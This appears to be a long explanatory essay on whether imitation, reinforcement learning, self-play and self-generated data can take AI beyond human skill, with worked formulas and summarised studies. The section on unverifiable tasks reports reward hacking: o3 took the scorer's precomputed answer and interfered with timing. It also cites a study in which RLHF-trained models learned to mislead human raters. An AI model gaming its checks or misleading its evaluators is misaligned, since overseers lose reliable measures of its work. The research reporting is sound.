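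In both studies, the robots' controls held the demonstrators back. Most adults can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, so the robots surpassed the demonstrations without surpassing human skill. Written text may have a similar shortcoming, because people often write in a hurry and leave out most of their reasoning. A model that made up for this would surpass the text it learned from but only match the skill of the people who wrote it.

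### How to recognise the limit of imitation

Imitation alone can probably take a system slightly beyond the best human in some fields. This is most likely where many top experts are about equally good and make different mistakes, because a model that gives the answer most of them would give can avoid many of their individual errors. Chalmers's premise requires only a small improvement on the best human, so this might be enough for that one capacity. But the gain cannot be repeated, because once a model always gives the majority answer, a vote among its copies would produce the same answer.

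Researchers could test for this limit by repeating the chess experiment in other fields, training models on sources whose skill is capped at a series of rising levels. If imitation is nearing its limit, the model's lead over its best source should shrink as the sources improve. In chess, the lead fell from about 500 rating points with a cap of 1000 to about 200 with a cap of 1300, and to nothing at a higher cap. Another sign would be that lowering the temperature, or taking a vote among many answers, no longer improves the score.

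If a model's remaining mistakes are mainly the same mistakes that experts in the field make, more examples from those experts are unlikely to help. Finding such mistakes requires a way to check answers that does not depend on the experts' opinions.

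## Learning from outcomes through reinforcement learning and self-play

A reward for success depends on what happened, not on what an expert would have done. Suppose that every expert at a game plays move A in some position and wins half the time, while move B would win 60% of the time. A learner trained on the experts' games will almost never play B, however many games it sees. But a learner rewarded for winning will find that B is better if it tries both moves often enough. Nobody has to know this in advance, so the reward works the same way after the learner has passed the best human.

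The learner does have to try B at some point, and it needs a reliable way to tell a win from a loss. Both conditions are easy to meet in board games and much harder elsewhere.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught program from 2017, which Yudkowsky cited against Chollet. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with random weights and the rules of Go. A single neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for every move, along with a forecast of the result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Training repeats four steps:

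1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network considers promising or that have led to good positions so far. The more often it explores a move, the higher the probability it finally gives that move.
2. **Play.** The program chooses moves this way for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. **Learn.** Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
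4. **Repeat.** The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. The best network then plays the next games.

In the third step, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ × ln pₐ

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v the network's forecast of it. For each move a, πₐ is the probability from the search and pₐ the probability from the network.

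The second term is ordinary imitation, but the network imitates its own search, which usually finds stronger moves than the network finds alone. As the network improves, the same search also becomes stronger because it starts from a better network, so the network never permanently matches it. After a longer training run of 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, far above the network's rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search.

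In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program 100–0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play and came to prefer others that were previously unknown.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but it played worse. The self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. As with language models, skill at predicting people was different from skill at the task itself.

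A program that starts from human examples can also surpass human level. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Its rating of 4,858 was lower than AlphaGo Zero's, though Master's use of human-designed board features may explain part of the difference. Language models are trained in a similar order, first on human text and then with rewards. The history of Go gives no reason to think that training in this order must stop at human skill.

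### What "superhuman" meant in Go

DeepMind announced that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American reported. Later research showed that a program that learns by self-play can still miss things an amateur would see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

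The most effective attack leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond until it is too late, and loses the ring. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had worked on the research, used this attack to win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help during play.

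Self-play makes such a gap likely because a program that practises against copies of itself learns from the positions those copies reach, and they seldom build and attack rings of this kind. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including repeated training against the attacks. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used variants of the same strategy.

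KataGo still beats any professional who plays in the usual way, so "superhuman" describes its results against people who don't know its weakness. A high rating doesn't guarantee competence in unusual positions. A system that counts as AI+ by its average performance could have similar gaps, which would matter most when someone is looking for them.

### Training language models on checkable answers

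AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go both to simulate future positions and to score finished games. Most tasks have no such rules, but some have a verifier. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks to train a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text. (Developers sometimes start from a model that has already had some further training.)

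In a common version, the model attempts each problem eight times. The verifier gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight fail, the mean and every advantage are 0. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

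A Go program can start learning from random moves because every game has a winner. A language model that wrote random words would almost never solve a mathematics problem, and so would almost never receive a reward. It has to start with what it learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe this starting point as both a help and a limit. It leads the model to sensible attempts, but attempts that depart from it are usually nonsense and go unrewarded, so the model may never find a new way of reasoning.

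### Does the training create new ability?

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether rewards teach a model to solve new problems or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

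pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts solves it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

Suppose a test has two such problems. The base model's pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to 0% on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model scores forty times higher on an ordinary test, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

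Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. In one experiment, they trained a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
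| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem competition paper, a base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. They contrasted this with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts they plotted.

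A model may guess the right answer after faulty reasoning, and 256 attempts allow many guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, trained models did better than base models at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand, and for 24 of 25 in one set, the base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found the same overall pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success in mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

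A better objection is that a falling total can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. This happens because further practice on problems the model can already solve makes it favour a few familiar approaches, which can crowd out the rare ones that worked elsewhere. Such practice can't widen the range of problems the model can solve, since a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

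When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's. In their version, failures count as −1, so the model learns to avoid what it has just tried. A refined method equalled or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but three of the improvements were less than half a percentage point. The fourth was ten points on a 30-problem competition, or three problems. These experiments show that the decline Yue and colleagues saw is avoidable, but they are much weaker evidence that rewards alone can greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve.

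Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a teacher. They looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with rewards. After three rounds, the average pass@256 of five models was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. Ordinary training with rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The new reasoning came at least partly from the teacher, so the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. It doesn't show how a model could surpass the best available teacher.

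### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The studies disagree partly because they tested different tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, and that it improved most where the base model had been weak. Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics and programming, which are already common in base models' training data.

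Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced both outcomes in a toy experiment. They first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a collection in which some digits were common and others rare. They then trained it further with a reward for each correct answer:

- With mostly common digits or an even mixture, the network's coverage shrank.
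- With mostly rare digits, its coverage grew at first, then shrank as the network forgot the common ones.
- A network that started the reward training from random weights lost no coverage, whichever digits it practised on.

This suggests that early training makes a network rely on what it has already learned, so that it improves most on easy problems. Its overall score rises on an unfamiliar task, where it has little to forget, but forgetting can outweigh the gains on a familiar one. The same explanation fits AlphaGo Zero, which had no earlier training to limit it. But recognising ten digits is very different from reasoning in language, and Nguyen and colleagues could control the early training only in the toy experiment.

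*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that rewards make a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. It also cites a formal result by Davis and Recht that methods of this kind make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

Researchers can read the same numbers in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that a model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during reinforcement learning, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Yue and colleagues' test, the second increase is a small gain in the range of problems the model can solve. Bangera and Gupta take it as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. The base model's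 score of 94.5% supports them, but the 2.4-point increase does not. More persuasively, they trained simple detectors to find reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and the detectors worked about equally well at 13 stages of training. This suggests that the model did not develop a clearer internal representation of what a mistake is.

The dispute matters less for the extension premise than it first appears to, because greater reliability on short problems can become new ability on long ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right. A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task in 36% of attempts. Although it has learned no new step, it can now do a task that was practically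 impossible for it before, so by Chalmers's behavioural standard it is better at the task.

A limit set by the base model need not be at human level. A larger base model, or one with better training data, can produce a wider range of attempts for rewards to reinforce. But there is a serious possibility that an advance beyond the best humans needs a step that no base model would take even once in a million attempts. More practice with the same rewards would not produce that step, just as a thousand copies of one researcher would not have an idea that the researcher could never have.

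### Curves that level off

Whether or not rewards create new ability, it matters how long they go on producing gains. The most thorough study of this is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. They found that a model's success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

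R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the success rate it produces.
- R₀ is the success rate before this training.
- A is the plateau that the curve approaches.
- M is the amount of computing power that produces half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For example, let R₀ be 20%, A be 60%, B be 1 and M be 1,000 processor-hours. The success rate is 40% after 1,000 hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase in processor-hours adds only about three percentage points, and no further increase would raise the success rate above 60%.

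The plateau depended on the training recipe. Larger models had higher plateaus, and so did models that could write longer chains of reasoning, although the latter learned more slowly at first. Larger batches of problems and some changes to the learning algorithm also raised the plateau. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Many other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its plateau. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it predicted the second half well.

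These plateaus are evidence that reinforcement learning eventually stops improving models if developers only add computing power. But the height of a plateau depends on the recipe and the difficulty of the test problems, and the formula has no term for human skill. Developers also raised the plateau by trial, without understanding the weights. A recipe that levelled off below the best humans would count against the extension premise only if nobody could find a change that raised its plateau. The curves measure the success rate of single attempts, so they cannot settle the dispute about reach.

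### When nothing can check the answer

The main constraint is that many tasks have no verifier, a program that can check answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training on verifiable rewards as highly effective but fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a business strategy is wise or a historical explanation is right. Experiments can test some other claims, but often too slowly to provide millions of rewards.

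Even simple verifiers make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program comparing final answers may reject a correct solution because the model wrote the answer in a different form. Chen and colleagues found that a more forgiving rule for locating the answer raised the base model's scores on all their tests. They conclude that some of the early gains from training come from learning to present answers in the form the verifier accepts. According to the textbook, a reward can be imperfect but must be reliable enough that pursuing it improves performance on the real task.

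A model that gets better at earning rewards will also get better at exploiting a flawed verifier. METR reported such a case in 2025, when it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. Verma's self-published handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

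Where no program can check the answer, developers often train a second neural network to predict which answers people would prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large judge stand for the truth and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. When a language model trained to please a small judge, its score from that judge kept rising, but its true score rose and then fell. They described the true gain with the formula

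d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Larger judges, and judges trained on more verdicts, allowed a higher peak. The judge's quality therefore limits how much training can improve the model, and training past the peak makes the model worse.

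People can be exploited in the same way. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people with limited time were more likely to approve its answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks.

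This is the most likely way for reinforcement learning to stall near human level. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, so human judges could take a system some way beyond their own skill, until they could no longer tell a better answer from a more convincing one. Proof checkers and real-world measurements don't have this problem.

### Whether skills transfer to other tasks

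Verifiers would matter less if training a model on mathematics also made it better at work that nobody can check. The early evidence was mixed. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Human raters preferred it to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks, such as personal writing.

Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning generally carried over to other tasks, while imitating worked solutions often made the model forget general skills. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but most of the other tasks, such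 as science questions and planning, had answers the researchers could check.

Nearly every measurement of transfer has this problem, because researchers need some way to score the result. For tasks that no program can score, they have to rely on human preferences, the same imperfect standard that limits the training. Good performance on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about a system's judgement in politics, management or philosophy. A system could surpass the best humans in mathematics long before anyone could tell whether it had done so in these fields.

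## Training on self-generated data and the risk of model collapse

In reinforcement learning, a model already learns partly from its own output, because it generates the attempts and only the score comes from elsewhere. To surpass the best humans, a system will probably need much more self-generated data. Human text contains few examples of work better than the best people can do, and developers may run short of it within a few years. They can train new models on text written by older ones, but the new models may copy the older models' mistakes and add their own. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse. If model collapse were unavoidable, machine learning would be hard to extend beyond human level, because the training data would get worse just when human examples stopped helping.

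### Why copies of copies lose variety

The simplest case involves no neural network, only a bell curve. Two numbers describe such a curve: its mean, and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw 100 points at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these points most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the points, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from it.
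3. Throw the points away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because points lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With n points, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n each generation, which is 0.99 here. After 100 generations it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original. There is a standard correction, which divides the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed the corrected version and showed that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays at 1 only because a few runs with a very large variance balance the many in which it has dwindled. For comparison, a number that gains or loses half its value with equal probability doesn't change on average, but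 one gain and one loss leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In a typical run of the bell-curve loop, the variance falls by about 1% a generation with the correction and about 2% without it. The uncorrected variance after 100 generations is therefore typically nearer 13% than 37%.

The mean drifts as well. Each fitted mean differs from the previous one by roughly a tenth of the current standard deviation, and later generations can't correct the error because the original data points are no longer available.

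Rare words disappear from text in a similar way. Suppose that a word makes up one in a million words and each generation writes a million words. The chance that the next text doesn't contain it at all is about 37%, and a model that learns only word frequencies can never bring it back. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word that occurs m times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least

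1 − e^(−m/k)

A word that occurs ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, but its guaranteed chance of surviving a hundred is only about 10%. A word that occurs a thousand times is almost certain to survive a hundred generations.

By the same mathematics, the number of generations before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points. This kind of sampling error is therefore a small risk for a developer with trillions of tokens and a dozen generations, except with very rare material. But a larger sample may not remove errors that arise because a network cannot represent its data exactly or because its training procedure favours the wrong patterns.

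### Nine generations of a small language model

The best-known experiment comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the collection and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. The next generation trained on that text, and so on for nine generations. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

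Training on real articles lowered the first model's perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens, from 115 to 34. Perplexity was higher in the later models, which were trained on generated text, although they kept part of what the first had learned. Given a passage about medieval English church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The later models' output was less varied, with more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also contained errors that the first model would almost never have produced.

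Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. These models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference.

Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" use of generated text, and their main experiment tested an extreme case in which they discarded all the real data and checked none of the output. The models also generated text by beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This favours common phrases and may have sped up the loss of rare ones. The experiment shows that repeated, careless training on generated text can ruin a small model, but developers have reasons to train differently.

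### Keeping the old data

When new text appears on the internet, the old text usually stays there. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested both replacing the training data with each new model's output and adding that output to the existing data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on real test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old. This held for every model size and both temperatures they tried, though the error rose faster at the low temperature when stories were replaced.

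They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d inputs to noisy examples. Each generation labels T examples using the previous generation's fitted weights, plus fresh noise of variance σ². Under replacement, the error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

so it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

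The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the noise from generation i affects only one part in i of the data at that point, and squaring the error turns 1/i into 1/i². Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop that discards the old data but generates a larger set each time, to match the number of examples in the accumulating loop. Its error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

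| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever more data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's. It shows that the original data matter as well as the amount of data. Accumulating data worked less well for images. A model that generated photographs of faces still got slowly worse, and it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

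However, keeping the error bounded does not improve the model. In the regression, every later generation is somewhat worse than the first, so a developer who followed this recipe would avoid collapse but gain nothing from a hundred rounds. The language models sometimes did improve slightly, but TinyStories is an odd stand-in for human text because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The small models were learning from much stronger ones throughout, which a system at the frontier cannot do because it has no stronger model to learn from.

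### When a small share of bad data is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by asking whether more data still help when a fixed share of them comes from a model. For a simple kind of linear regression with many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. Adding data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. For example, suppose σ² and c² are 1, d is 100 and p is 10%. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a million, it is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, and more data cannot bring it below 0.01.

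The paper is known for claiming that just 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. With p at 1%, the formula gives an error floor of 0.0001, and the synthetic data don't double the error until there are more than a million examples. "Collapse" here means that progress eventually stops, and the model may be very good by then.

The result also requires the synthetic data to have a consistent error that doesn't shrink as more are added. If c² is close to zero, so is the floor. Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on language models that wrote children's stories, using GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters or slightly more. The synthetic stories were of high quality, and moderate amounts of them slowed the gains from extra data. They expected performance to plateau eventually. In their theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches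 zero as real data become plentiful.

The two regression results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error need not grow without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may stop falling. The second result is the more relevant warning for the extension premise, since a method whose products stop improving is almost as bad for that premise as one whose products get worse. The warning applies most clearly to systematic mistakes, such as a misconception that a model repeats in everything it writes, because random slips tend to cancel out.

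### One word for eight kinds of failure

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 publications. One counts any rise in error, another requires the error to grow without limit, and others concern the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

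The definitions can describe different effects even in the bell-curve loop. In the version with the corrected variance, the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected distance from the original curve grow without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume things developers don't do, such as deleting all the real data after each generation. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it.) They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. This matters especially for going beyond human level, because the first solutions better than anything people have found will be rare in a model's output, and a training loop could lose them while keeping its average error low.

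### Selecting the good output

A model that sometimes produces excellent answers could teach its successor a lot if those answers could be separated from the rest. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this on a mathematical task in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for five-by-five matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true value. When the model gave a single answer, it was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time, so the model's probabilities did not reliably identify its correct answers.

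The researchers then had the model label new matrices and trained fresh networks on the results. A network trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original number, performed worse than the model that had labelled them. When a program compared each answer with the true eigenvalues and kept only the correct ones, accuracy nearly doubled.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. For a simplified task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if p is below

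p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and fails completely if p is above it. The condition means that right answers must outnumber wrong ones after the selection. Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that p* is 0.75. If 60% of the generated answers are wrong, it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong answers out of every hundred, and training works. If 80% are wrong, it keeps 18 right and 24 wrong, and the successor learns the mistakes. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new network overtook the old one when p* was about 0.65. A verifier that keeps every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones achieves that.

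A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, a Llama-2 model learned to summarise news from an eighth of a large collection of articles, then wrote summaries for all of it. Using Llama-3 to select summaries helped about as little as selecting at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favoured examples that are easy to learn from, and they point out that the additional articles added new information. The best method was to compare each generated summary with one written by a professional. A network trained on the top eighth chosen this way did better than one trained on all the human summaries.

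Good selection therefore lets a model learn from its best work, but the standard for selection has to come from outside the model. The two experiments used a program that calculates eigenvalues and a set of human summaries. The program's answers are correct however skilled the model becomes, but the human summaries could not have been used to judge much better ones. Selection can also reduce variety. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. A verifier that accepts only familiar-looking proofs would have this effect even if every proof it accepted was valid.

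### Models that write their own problems

Feng and colleagues could generate as many matrices as they liked, but a supply of good problems is usually limited too. In some recent loops the model writes the problems as well as the answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) is an early and clear example, in which a single pretrained language model plays both parts:

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new one, consisting of a short computer program and an input.
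2. A computer runs the program and rejects it if it contains errors, does something unsafe or gives varying results. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model tries to solve tasks of three kinds. It has to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Running code shows whether each solution is right. Training rewards the model for correct solutions, and also for writing tasks from which it can still learn.

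A model that generates its own programming tasks can set problems that are harder than it can solve and still have the answers. For example, it can write a program that multiplies two large primes, then try to recover the primes from the product. No expert has to write or mark such a task. However, running code only shows what programs do, and skill at these tasks may not carry over to medicine or law.

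R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without running code. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The challenger earns more when the solver's answers disagree. A simple reward of this kind is

1 − 2 × |s − ½|

where s is the share of answers that match the most common one. A question with s at 90% earns 0.2, and one with s at 50% earns the maximum of 1.

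Voting is least reliable on the questions that earn the most reward. It helps when most attempts are right. But if each of eleven attempts is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong answers are the same, the majority is right on only about 25% of the questions, and training mostly reinforces the mistake. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's paper reports that using two copies of a model, one for each role, works better than using a single model for both, but that progress levels off after a few rounds. One reason may be that the answers chosen by vote get worse. Another may be that the challenger has no knowledge the solver lacks, so it runs out of useful questions.

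*Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several other loops. They differ mainly in what they take from outside the model:

| Loop | What decides the correct answer | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Running the code | Results of programs |
| R-Zero | A vote among the solver's answers | Nothing beyond pretraining |
| Agent0 | A vote among the solver's answers | Results from tools |
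| SPICE | Reference answers drawn from documents | Documents |

Another loop, R-Few, uses labelled examples both to guide the questions and to train the solver. All of these loops start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Developers often advertise such loops as using "zero data", which only means that nobody supplies a set of problems.

Much of the 2026 work gives these loops richer sources of information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions for a second model that can use a search engine. The paper reports that earlier loops often did poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lacked varied data and tools, and that its own loop can match or exceed strong systems trained on human-written questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the method to images. One model describes a scene and writes a question about it, a second writes code that draws the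 scene, and a third answers the question. *MM-Zero* reports gains on a wide range of visual reasoning tests. These results are useful, but matching a system trained on human-written questions falls far short of surpassing the people who wrote them.

Other projects try to postpone the plateau by choosing better tasks. *Learning What to Practice* records the causes of recurring mistakes and writes new questions about them. *SPADE* stores earlier practice environments and the skills they exercise, and uses both to guide the design of new environments. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a challenger learns to set tasks at the limit of the solver's ability, and a verifier replaces the vote. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge can make open-ended tasks possible, but one that is another copy of the same model may share the solver's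 misconceptions.

AlphaGo Zero is still the clearest case of a system surpassing the best humans by training on data it generated itself. The rules of Go determined the winner of every game, however strong the play. Among the training loops for language models, those that run code come closest to having such a reliable way to check results.

### How to judge a proposed loop

Someone who wants to know whether a loop can take a system beyond human level can examine it in this order:

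1. Write down everything that reaches the model from outside during one round, such as experimental results, documents, human labels or the output of programs. Results of computation count, because a model often can't predict what a program will print. If nothing is on the list, the loop may still make the model more consistent, but it will probably level off soon.
2. Find out what checks the answers and how often it is wrong. Take a few hundred answers, judge them by a slower and more reliable method, and estimate p, φ and ψ. The share of wrong answers should be well below p*. The formula is only a rough guide for tasks with many possible answers.
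3. Ask whether the check would still work on an answer better than any human could give, as a proof checker would but a panel of experts might not.
4. Check whether the loop keeps its original data and whether its selection favours easy or familiar examples.
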